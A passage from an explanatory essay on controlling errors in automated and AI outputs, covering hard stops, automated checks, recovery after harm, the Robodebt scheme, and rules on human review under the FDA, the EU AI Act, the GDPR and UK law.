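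Fixed templates use wording that an expert has approved in advance, with a few blanks for the software to fill in. A template for blood thinners would always include the signs of bleeding that need urgent care, so the doctor doesn't have to remember to add them if the software leaves them out. The software can still choose the wrong template or put the wrong information in a blank. A mistake in the template itself is worse because it reaches every patient who receives that template. Patients may also learn to skip long standard warnings.

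A hard stop prevents the user from continuing until the output meets a condition, whereas a doctor can dismiss a warning. For example, the clinic's software could refuse to send any reply with an ibuprofen dose above the maximum. This works best with a template that has a separate field for the dose, since a program might not recognise a dose written as "ten of the blue tablets".

The limit does not block a wrong dose below the maximum. If a child should take 100 milligrams and the draft recommends 400, the hard stop for adults will let the error through. A lower limit would block more errors but also more correct doses, since some patients need unusually high ones. The clinic would then need to let doctors override the hard stop, and they might begin to do so out of habit.

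Prevention through built-in limits requires a precise definition of what the software may not do. Manheim and Homewood point out that for such a limit to be enough without human oversight, its designers have to describe every relevant situation in advance. This is feasible for a fuel injector or a maximum dose, but nobody can list every way a reply might mislead a patient.

### Checking by computer

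Some errors are visible before release but take too long for a person to find. A doctor could compare every drug in a draft with the patient's full list of allergies and prescriptions, but a program can do this with the same thoroughness every time.

Reconciliation compares two records that should agree. The clinic's program could check the drugs in a draft against the allergy list, and the patient's number on the draft against the one on the original message. At the end of the day, it could compare the number of messages with the number of replies to find patients who never received a reply.

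These comparisons depend on the records. If the clinic never recorded the penicillin allergy, the draft and the record will agree, and the program will find nothing wrong.

An independent calculation uses a separate program to work out the result again. For example, the program might calculate a child's dose from their weight and compare it with the dose in the draft. This can reveal a mistake in the original calculation, but it can reveal a wrong weight only if the second program gets the weight from another source, such as a recent measurement by a nurse.

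A program can also look for patterns that nobody could see in a single reply. If the share of drafts advising an appointment falls from 30% to 20% after a software update, either patients' problems have changed or the software has. Someone should find out which, even if each draft looks reasonable on its own.

People still have to deal with what automated checks find. If 20 of 10,000 drafts contradict the record and the program flags 18 of them along with 1% of the others, a doctor will receive about 118 flagged drafts. Only about 15% of these contain a real contradiction, but that is up from 0.2% of all drafts, and the program can show the doctor which two entries to compare. The automated check therefore makes human review suitable for an error that was otherwise hard to find.

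### Repairing harm after release

Recovery begins when someone discovers that an output was wrong. The organisation then has to stop the error from recurring, find everyone affected and undo the harm if it can.

For every reply, the clinic should record the text it sent, the patient who received it, and the versions of the software and medical guidance used to produce it. If a version turns out to be faulty, the clinic can then list the patients who received its advice. Without these records, staff might have to read every reply to find those patients.

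In a recall, the organisation takes back something it has released. A manufacturer can use batch numbers to recall a faulty drug, and the clinic can withdraw a message that the patient has not opened. Reversal undoes the effect, for example by cancelling a prescription before the patient collects it or refunding a wrongful charge. Neither recall nor reversal helps a patient who has already taken the drug.

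Notifying the people affected lets them know what went wrong and what they should do now. A patient who took too much ibuprofen may need a blood test, while someone who received outdated vaccination advice may only need another appointment. Letters may not reach people who have moved, and vague ones may frighten patients without helping them.

Compensation is usually money for harm that the organisation cannot reverse. It may pay for an injured patient's treatment or replace their lost income, but it does not undo the injury. An organisation should not treat harm as reversible just because it can afford to compensate people.

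All of these measures depend on someone discovering the error, and an error may harm people for a long time without anyone recognising it. A patient whose dose is too low may think the illness is just hard to treat. A person who is paid too little in benefits may assume the government calculated the amount correctly.

The success rates of the steps multiply here, as they do in a review. If the clinic discovers 60% of harmful errors, traces 90% of the patients involved, and reaches half of those patients in time, it prevents or reverses the harm in only 27% of cases (60% × 90% × 50%). Better records can raise the share of patients traced, but they won't help with errors that nobody discovers.

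SBS News' *Nearly 44,000 Australians are owed Centrelink refunds. Some died without knowing* reports on people who had overpaid debts to Australia's welfare agency. The agency had refunded only 338 of the 44,000 people who might be owed money. About 2,700 of those owed refunds had died before the agency identified the problem.

Organisations also have reasons not to look for failures. Manheim and Homewood note that firms may hide them or avoid searching for them aggressively. They add that feedback can mask an error, as with software that predicts crime. If it sends more police to one district, officers will record more crime there, and the new records will seem to confirm the prediction.

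An organisation that relies on recovery therefore has to search for errors instead of waiting for complaints. The clinic could ask patients two weeks after a reply whether their symptoms have improved, and could check whether any have since gone to hospital.

### Controls for the six failures

The clinic can now assign controls to each failure and decide what the doctor's review is still for.

| Failure | Main controls | What review still adds |
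|---|---|---|
| Impossible dose | Hard stop at the maximum dose | Finds doses below the maximum that are wrong for this patient |
| Contradiction of the record | Automated comparison with allergies and prescriptions | Finds facts that appear only in the patient's message or an old letter |
| Omitted warning | Template with fixed warnings for each drug | Adds warnings that this patient's circumstances call for |
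| Outdated guidance in every reply | Expiry date on stored guidance, and tracing of past replies | Catches the fault if a doctor knows about the change |
| Wrong recipient | Hard stop if patient numbers do not match | Finds text that does not fit the patient's question |
| Harm apparent weeks later | No automated advice on new symptoms, and follow-up of patients | Helps mainly if the doctor obtains more information |

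When guidance goes out of date, discovering the change quickly matters as much as correcting the advice well. A doctor who has not heard about the change will reasonably approve each draft. If the clinic sends 500 replies about vaccines a month and takes three months to notice, 1,500 patients will have received the old advice. A weekly comparison with the official guidance would limit this to about 115. An expiry date on the stored advice could prevent the error entirely by blocking drafts until someone confirms that the advice is current, but only if the official guidance does not change before that date.

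The same kind of fault occurs outside medicine. Information Age reports that an Australian benefits system cancelled the payments of 1,009 job seekers because its automated decisions had not been updated.

Sending test results to the wrong person calls for prevention because the clinic can't make the recipient forget them. If it happens, the clinic should still notify the affected patient and ask the recipient to delete the message. Taking the address directly from the original message would remove one cause of the error, but that address may belong to a relative who wrote from their own account.

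The cough is the hardest case. Following up after two weeks may catch a serious illness sooner, but some patients will not answer and some will already have lost valuable time. If the clinic thinks this delay could cause irreversible harm, it should have doctors handle these messages from the start.

In this example, the main control for each of the six failures is something other than review. Review is the main control for other errors, such as a draft based on a misunderstanding of the patient's question. No program can reliably rule out such a misunderstanding, but a doctor who reads the question and the draft has a good chance of noticing it. Having software check dose limits and allergies would also give the doctor more time to do this.

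### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia ran a scheme, popularly called "Robodebt", to reclaim welfare overpayments. An error in its calculation method led the government to demand money from hundreds of thousands of people who did not owe it. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, reported on the scheme in 2023. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces much of the commission's overview.

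Under Australian law, a person's benefit depended on their earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures from employers often covered a whole year. Robodebt divided these figures evenly across the fortnights in the period and compared the average with what the person had reported. If the average was too high for the benefit the person had received, and they had not provided other evidence, the system calculated a debt.

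The method fails when income is irregular. Someone might have no work for 13 fortnights, claim benefits, and then earn A$2,000 a fortnight for the other 13. Their annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would treat them as having earned A$1,000 in each fortnight they were out of work, and demand back benefits they were entitled to.

An official who checked only the calculation would miss this error and approve the debt, because the annual income matches the tax record and the division is correct. The official would need payslips or bank statements to find the error in one case. Finding it in the method required someone to compare the calculation with the law.

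Before Robodebt, officials examined about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They contacted each recipient and, if necessary, required employers to provide more detailed pay records. The new scheme started with 866,857 possible overpayments, which would have taken about 43 years to review properly at the old pace.

Human review would not have been enough either, unless the reviewers had different evidence or a different rule. *Services Australia's Income Compliance Program* (Manthorpe, 2021), a Commonwealth Ombudsman investigation report, describes an interim stage that began in July 2015. Staff handled about 100,000 discrepancies by hand, but they used the method that the software would later automate.

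The flaw was detectable before the scheme began, and government lawyers detected it. Several other people and organisations also identified it later:

| When | Who raised the problem | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers and policy staff in the social services department | The proposal to Cabinet did not mention averaging |
| December 2016 | The national body for community services | Ministers defended the scheme |
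| During the scheme | Tribunal members who overturned individual debts | The department dealt with those cases and kept averaging |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm, in draft advice | Nobody finalised the advice or acted on it |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer | The government stopped relying on averaging alone two months later |

The decision rule calls for preventing this error. The government could have required evidence of fortnightly earnings before the system created a debt. That would have reduced both the number of debts and the expected savings, which may explain why the requirement was unattractive. In November 2019 the government announced it would stop creating debts from averaged tax data alone.

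Releasing the scheme in stages could also have limited the harm. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact, so the department had reason to expect that averaging would decide most cases. But it did not properly evaluate the pilots. In September 2016 the scheme expanded from a trial with about 1,000 people to 20,000 notices a week.

The department relied on the recipients to find the error. The debt notices did not explain the calculation, and the first letters left out the responsible team's telephone number. Some of the debts went back five years, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Many people never received a letter because they had moved.

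### The cost of late recovery

The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2) [2021] FCA 634* (2021) records that the government had wrongly claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about $751 million from about 381,000 of them.

Refunding this money was difficult because the system did not record which debts came from averaging. Staff had to examine the debts one by one. By August 2020 they had identified 525,648 averaged debts, about 70% of all the debts in the scheme. According to Manthorpe, the agency estimated that it might still have missed between 2,000 and 6,000.

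The agency also kept collecting each debt until someone had classified it. Manthorpe thought it should have paused collection of all the debts, because a short delay in collecting a valid debt does much less harm than collecting an invalid one. The agency replied that its system could not easily freeze only the debts from this scheme. A label on each debt and a way to pause collection would have made recovery from the errors faster and less harmful, and both would have been much easier to build before the scheme started.

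Most refunds went out between July and November 2020. In January 2025, Services Australia's *Robodebt refunds* page still mentioned a very small number of people who had not received theirs because the agency lacked their contact or bank details.

Repaying the money did not undo all the harm. The government settled a class action for $112 million in 2021, and the court approved a further $475 million on 23 June 2026. SBS reports that about 125,000 claimants will share the second amount, an average of $3,800 each. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the claimants' lawyers expect to pay fixed amounts between October 2026 and March 2027. Payments to people who chose an individual assessment should start in mid-2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

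Some of the harm was irreversible. The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after the scheme pursued them for debts.

The scheme also failed to save money. At the launch of the commission's report, the Prime Minister quoted its estimate that the government spent about $971 million on running the scheme and winding it back, and saved about $406 million, for a net loss of $565 million (*Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*). That estimate dates from 2023, so it excludes the later $475 million settlement.

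The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended controls at several stages. Officials should attach to a proposal any advice on whether it needs a change in the law, which might prevent an unlawful scheme from starting. The agency should bring tribunal decisions that raise important legal issues to senior staff, who can then recognise a fault in the method from a few cases. Staff should not collect a debt while someone is disputing it, unless the law expressly allows them to. Pausing collection limits the harm even when nobody yet knows who is right.

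### When prevention fails and layers breed complacency

Prevention can fail too. A hard stop may contain the wrong limit, break after an update or miss a dose written in an unusual way. Knight Capital's old trading function once had a mechanism to stop it, but the company moved that code and the function then ran without it. If a hard stop fails, the clinic may not notice, because it sees no blocked drafts and concludes that the software has made no errors.

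Preventive controls can fail, which is a good reason to test them and back them up. A clinic, for example, can enter impossible doses into a copy of its system after every update to confirm that the system blocks them. The risk of failure is a weak reason to replace prevention with human review where reviewers can't see the error. In that case, the backup has to be a way to discover and repair the harm later.

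People may also take less care when they believe another layer will catch their mistakes. As with more accurate software, the extra layer still helps unless it raises the doctors' miss rate by a larger factor than it cuts the number of dangerous doses reaching them. A hard stop that blocks few dangerous doses can therefore do more harm than good, but one that blocks most of them can help even if doctors become much less attentive.

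The clinic can reduce this risk by telling doctors exactly what the hard stop covers. A doctor who knows it blocks only doses above the adult maximum has a reason to keep checking children's doses. A message that reads only "dose checked" suggests there is nothing left to do.

A layer of control can also give managers false confidence. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated Robodebt in 2017, officials gave it misleading explanations. Its report criticised many practical faults but accepted that the system calculated debts accurately from the information available. Ministers and officials then cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful, which made the error easier to defend.

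APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, quotes the commissioner's criticism of four bodies that might have been expected to hinder the scheme: the Ombudsman, the information commissioner's office, the tribunal and an office that coordinates government legal services. The tribunal did overturn debts, but the department treated each decision as a problem with one case. An organisation that relies on several layers of oversight should therefore check whether each layer can detect the error and whether anyone is required to stop the system when it does.

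## What the law and regulators accept as human review

A benefits office can comply with a rule on human review while its reviewers miss most of the errors. Regulators usually ask whether a person can check and change an output, and seldom ask how many errors that person finds. Each rule therefore ensures only some of the conditions that effective review requires and leaves the rest to the organisation. Organisations also have a strong reason to say that a person reviews their outputs, because several of these laws then impose fewer duties on them.

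### Advice that a clinician can check

A US law of 2016 exempts some software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device. FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, explains the four criteria for the exemption. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work with medical information, such as diagnoses and test results, and it must support a professional's decision without dictating it. The fourth criterion makes the lighter regulation depend on human review, as in FDA's example of the materials check. The software must be intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

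The FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language what information the software needs, how it arrives at its recommendations and how it performed in clinical studies. One example in the guidance is software that lists treatment options for end-stage kidney disease. It identifies the clinical guidelines it uses, shows how the patient's details match them, and indicates whether any expected information was missing from the record. Indicating missing information is especially useful, because a doctor who sees only a list of treatments can't tell what information the software lacked.

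FDA does not accept that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision meets the fourth criterion, because a healthcare professional is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis of the advice. The agency bases this partly on automation bias, which it says increases when people have to act urgently because they don't have time to consider other information adequately.

Whether FDA enforces device requirements for software can depend on how soon the predicted event would occur. One of FDA's examples is software that predicts future cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for this software if it meets the other criteria, but would do so if the same software predicted an event within the next 24 hours. At a public meeting in March, transcribed as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software,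 Final Guidance* (2026), an official added that not every warning about the next 24 hours fails the test, because the result depends on whether the professional has time to consider the reasons for the warning.

Software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm, like the systems that nurses Hart and Beebe disagreed with, also counts as a device. Hospitals can still use it, but having a nurse check the alarm does not exempt its manufacturer from device regulation.

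FDA is probably right that urgency weakens a review, but having enough time does not guarantee a good one. The doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes for six written cases, and those who received flawed advice from ChatGPT still scored lower. The fourth criterion also concerns what the software is intended to let doctors do, so a developer could meet it even if most doctors never opened the explanation. In its guidance, FDA says that some developers may need usability tests to find out whether they meet the criterion, but at the March meeting the official said that FDA had no specific recommendations on what kind of test would show this.

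The same official said that software based on a large language model may qualify if it sufficiently enables independent review. A developer could link each recommendation to the relevant passage of a clinical guideline for the doctor to read. The model's own explanation is a weaker basis for review because, like the recommendation, it can be fluent but wrong.

FDA is considering a broader approach to devices that use generative AI. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes an August discussion paper in which FDA acknowledges that some users may be unable to recognize incorrect outputs and may rely on them. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), FDA would treat a function that a clinician continuously supervises differently from one that acts alone. But it would also assess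 the device somewhat as doctors are assessed, first testing its knowledge and safety, then looking for evidence that it works in realistic clinical conditions. The discussion paper does not commit FDA to this approach.

Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that health care providers are lobbying FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the companies are best equipped to evaluate them. The argument is good for errors that show up only across thousands of patients, which no single doctor can see, but weaker for errors that are obvious at the bedside.

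### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies most of its human oversight requirements to systems it classes as high-risk, including many used for hiring, education and border control. The European Commission has estimated that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market fall into this class. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the developer, to design such a system so that people can effectively oversee it. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence.

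The European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the amended text, lists five things that the overseer must be able to do, as far as this is appropriate and proportionate. They correspond to only some of the links in the chain:

| What the overseer must be able to do | Link in the chain |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Reviewer looks and recognises the error |
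| Remain aware of automation bias | Reviewer looks and recognises the error |
| Interpret the output correctly | Reviewer recognises the error |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Reviewer acts |
| Interrupt the system so that it stops safely | Reviewer acts |

The list is strongest on the power to act. If an exam board's marking software gave staff no way to change a mark, it would plainly break the rule. But the list does not mention access to the student's script, which a reviewer needs to find a wrong mark, or time to read it. Software that showed staff only the marks might still break the general requirement of effective oversight, but the Article sets no detection rate for deciding whether it does.

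Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names. In an earlier opinion, the European Parliament warned that a human in the loop is not always a feasible corrective, but the final Act does not repeat this warning. It requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of the bias, and someone who is aware of it can still follow wrong advice.

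Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that placing the duty on the provider is wrong, or at least incomplete. The provider has to enable awareness of automation bias, but motivation and working conditions also cause that bias, and the provider does not control them. A bank could buy credit-scoring software with excellent warnings and then give each employee 300 applications a day.

They also argue that enforcement is difficult, because to prove that an overseer relied too much on the software, an authority needs to know what the right decision would have been. For many decisions, such as which job applicant to hire, that may be impossible to know. An authority could get round part of this problem with seeded errors, which have a known right answer. For example, it could compare how often bank staff accept a wrong credit score with how often they make the same mistake without seeing the score. This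 could show that the bank's process makes bias likely, though it would not prove that bias affected a particular customer.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers how authorities might test compliance, from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure how effective the oversight is. A checklist can confirm that a system has a stop button, but testing whether staff press it at the right time requires an experiment.

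The Act sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The second check adds less if both people tend to make the same mistakes. Even if they work separately, they may well do so when they look at the same blurred photograph next to the same suggested name.

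EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The waiver can therefore remove the second check where a mistake would be especially serious, such as a false match that could lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border.

High-risk systems do not have to comply with Article 14 yet. The date was to have been 2 August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed it. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July, less than a week before the original deadline. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives two new dates:

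- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration.
- 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

The European Commission said more time was needed because the technical standards were late. These standards help companies understand what to do and authorities know what to check, and the bodies that write them missed an August 2025 deadline. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* also describes a grace period for some systems already on the market, so parts of the Act may not apply to those systems until even later.

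### Decisions that software makes alone

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when a decision is based solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. An organisation can make such decisions only in limited circumstances, for example with the person's explicit consent. When it relies on consent or a contract, the person has the right to have a human intervene, to express their view and to contest the decision.

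In the SCHUFA case, formally *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU Court of Justice made it harder for organisations to get around the word "solely" by having an employee press the final button. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that uses software to score how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused someone a loan after getting information from SCHUFA, and SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

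Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that the Court relied on the German court's statement that lenders refused a loan in almost every case where the score was too low. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that the Court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person affected does not invoke it.

The ruling takes account of how much the output determined the result, as well as who took the last step. This is a sensible way to stop organisations from using a formality to avoid the law. However, frequent agreement with the software does not prove that a review is bad, because even a perfect reviewer accepts nearly every score if the software is accurate. A lender also cannot tell from the ruling whether its staff would notice when a score is based on another person's debts.

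The rights to human intervention and to contest a decision are recovery controls, so a borrower can use them only after discovering an error, for example that another person's debt affected the score. The employee who reconsiders the case then needs evidence from outside the original credit file, such as a bank's confirmation that the debt belongs to someone else. With only the file, the employee will probably make the same mistake as the software.

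The European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of a package of reforms in November 2025. A draft from the Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws, appeared to drop the change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups.

### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

Since 5 February 2026, UK law has treated a decision as solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision", as Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms* quotes it. When applying this test, an organisation must consider how far it reached the decision through profiling, which means using software to evaluate someone's characteristics or behaviour.

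The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* explains that the rules apply only if the decision also has a legal or similarly significant effect. If it does, the organisation has to tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

The ICO consulted on draft guidance about these rules until 29 May 2026. According to Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM some relaxations but no free pass*, the draft maintains that human involvement must be active and not tokenistic. The ICO's accompanying *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently.

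Some organisations do not realise that they are making automated decisions. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean for AI* reports that the ICO spoke to 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. The ICO concluded that many employers who automate recruitment probably rely on solely automated decisions for part of the process.

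Suppose software scores 1,000 job applicants, rejects 800 and passes 200 to a recruiter, who reads all 200 applications carefully. The recruiter is meaningfully involved in choosing among the 200 but has no part in the 800 rejections, and never sees a good applicant whom the software wrongly rejected. The employer may still believe that a person makes its hiring decisions, because the recruiter reviewed everyone it hired.

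Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment* reports that the ICO expects employers to monitor for bias, including through monthly reviews, and to explain how candidates can challenge a decision and request human review. The monthly reviews are valuable because they can reveal bias that isn't visible in any single application.

In its audit advice for AI, the ICO also suggests "mystery shopping", in which an organisation gives reviewers deliberately misleading data and checks whether they disagree with the software when they should. This is much like a test with seeded errors, and it comes close to testing the detection rate. An employer that does it will learn far more about its review than one that only checks whether recruiters have permission to overrule a score.

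Under the UK test, a decision with meaningful human involvement falls outside the rules on automated decisions, so the person affected loses the specific rights those rules provide. A review that is active enough to count as meaningful but catches few errors could therefore leave people worse off than no review, because it adds little protection before the decision and removes some afterwards. An organisation can avoid this by offering the same rights to everyone, whether or not the law requires it.

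### Medicines manufacturing

In July 2025 the European Commission consulted on a draft Annex 22 to its guidelines on good manufacturing practice, the standards that drug factories have to meet. Under the draft, critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, should not use generative AI, models that keep learning while in use, or models that may give different outputs for identical inputs. Manufacturers could use generative AI for less critical work, but qualified staff would have to make sure that its outputs were suitable.

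The draft combined a prevention control for the most serious uses with human review for the others. A manufacturer could reasonably object that the exclusion applies even when errors are easy to detect. If a language model copies batch numbers from scanned forms and a separate program checks every number against the production record, the result may be safer than having a tired clerk copy them. But compliance with the exclusion is easy to check, and the exclusion does not depend on a manufacturer's optimistic estimate of how many errors its staff will catch.

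The draft also addressed a situation that can arise with any kind of model, in which a company tests the model less thoroughly because a person will check its output. The draft would have required the company to describe the operator's responsibility, monitor the operator's training and consistent performance as with any other manual process, and keep records of the review. For riskier processes or less tested models, it might also have required someone to check every output.

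This explicitly calls for more evidence about the person when there is less evidence about the software. Drug manufacturers are well placed to provide it, since they already test the people who inspect vials for cracks and particles. But a company could monitor "performance" by doing little more than confirming that operators complete their checks on time. To find out how many errors operators catch, the company would have to include known errors among the outputs they check.

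### Compliant reviews that miss errors

An organisation can do what each of these rules asks and still let errors through. The table gives one example for each.

| Rule | What it mainly secures | How an error could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| FDA's fourth criterion | Evidence within reach and time to read it | A doctor could read the guideline behind a recommendation but does not open it |
| Article 14 of the AI Act | Ability to understand the output and power to act | An examiner sees a plausible mark but not the student's script |
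| Two-person rule in the AI Act | A second check before anyone acts | Someone who closely resembles a suspect fools both people |
| Article 22 of the GDPR | A chance to correct the decision afterwards | A borrower never learns that the score included another person's debt |
| UK test of meaningful involvement | An active reviewer | An official carefully checks a payment against the same wrong income record that the software used |
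| Draft Annex 22 | Monitoring of the operator's performance | The monitoring never includes one rare kind of defect |

A review can look thorough to an inspector and achieve very little. The weaker letter reviewer changed 550 of 10,000 drafts, too many to easily dismiss as a token effort, but reduced the number of wrong letters only from 200 to 189.

A control can also reduce errors without removing the office's legal duties. Suppose a program compared each letter with payroll records and corrected 150 of the 200 errors, with no person involved. This would protect claimants much better than the reviewer did, but the decisions would still be solely automated, so the office would have to provide the legal safeguards. The office therefore has to work out separately which controls reduce errors and which duties the law imposes.

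### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

Some critics think that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. Ben Green, an American researcher who studies governments' use of algorithms, made the best-known version of this argument in 2022, after examining 41 policies that called for people to oversee government algorithms. The research he reviewed suggested that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He concluded that the policies give a false sense of security, which makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms and for agencies and suppliers to avoid responsibility for any harm they cause.

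Green proposed that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it would have to justify using one for that decision at all and provide evidence that its proposed oversight will work. The public could then examine this justification, and the agency could go ahead only after democratic approval.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, also warned in a September 2025 paper that many common assumptions about how people monitor automated decisions are too optimistic. One such assumption is that a caseworker who has an override button will notice every case that calls for it.

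Robodebt gives some support to Green's worry about false security, because ministers and officials used the Ombudsman's 2017 report to defend the scheme. But the report came from an outside investigation, whereas Green was mainly concerned with people who oversee individual decisions. It is also hard to know how often an agency would have abandoned a bad algorithm if it could not have promised human oversight.

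Green's claim about people's abilities may be too general. Transcriptionists removed most of the serious errors from dictated medical notes, and radiologists who worked with AI in the Swedish trial found more cancers than pairs of radiologists without it. Human review can work when people have the right skills and evidence. This objection does only limited damage to Green's proposal, because an agency would still have to find out whether its own review resembles these examples.

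Nuclear regulators already expect a demonstration before a plant relies on people to act during a fire. A benefits agency could likewise test its caseworkers with deliberately planted errors and then begin with a small group of claims. One practical objection is that an agency cannot prove in advance that a review will work, since the result depends on its staff, workload and software. The test results would be imperfect, but far better than assuming the review works.

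Cost is a stronger objection. A town council that uses software to plan its rubbish collections should not need a formal experiment and a public hearing to show that someone can correct the timetable. Demanding the same proof for every system would also delay useful ones, leaving the decisions to people who make mistakes too. It would be reasonable to require more evidence when errors could cause serious or irreversible harm, and little or none when they are easy to fix.

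Laux and Ruschemeier, who cite Green, suggest a less drastic reform that would keep the duty of oversight but incorporate current research on automation bias into the standards for meeting it. This could improve many reviews without a public vote on each system. But it would help only if the standards led companies to measure how their reviewers perform, because a company could follow the latest advice on training and screen design and still have reviewers who miss most errors.

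Human involvement can also be justified for reasons other than catching errors. An official can use discretion, and a claimant may find it degrading to have only a machine decide. These are good reasons to give people a right to a hearing, but an agency still needs evidence that hearings reduce errors before it relies on them as an error control.
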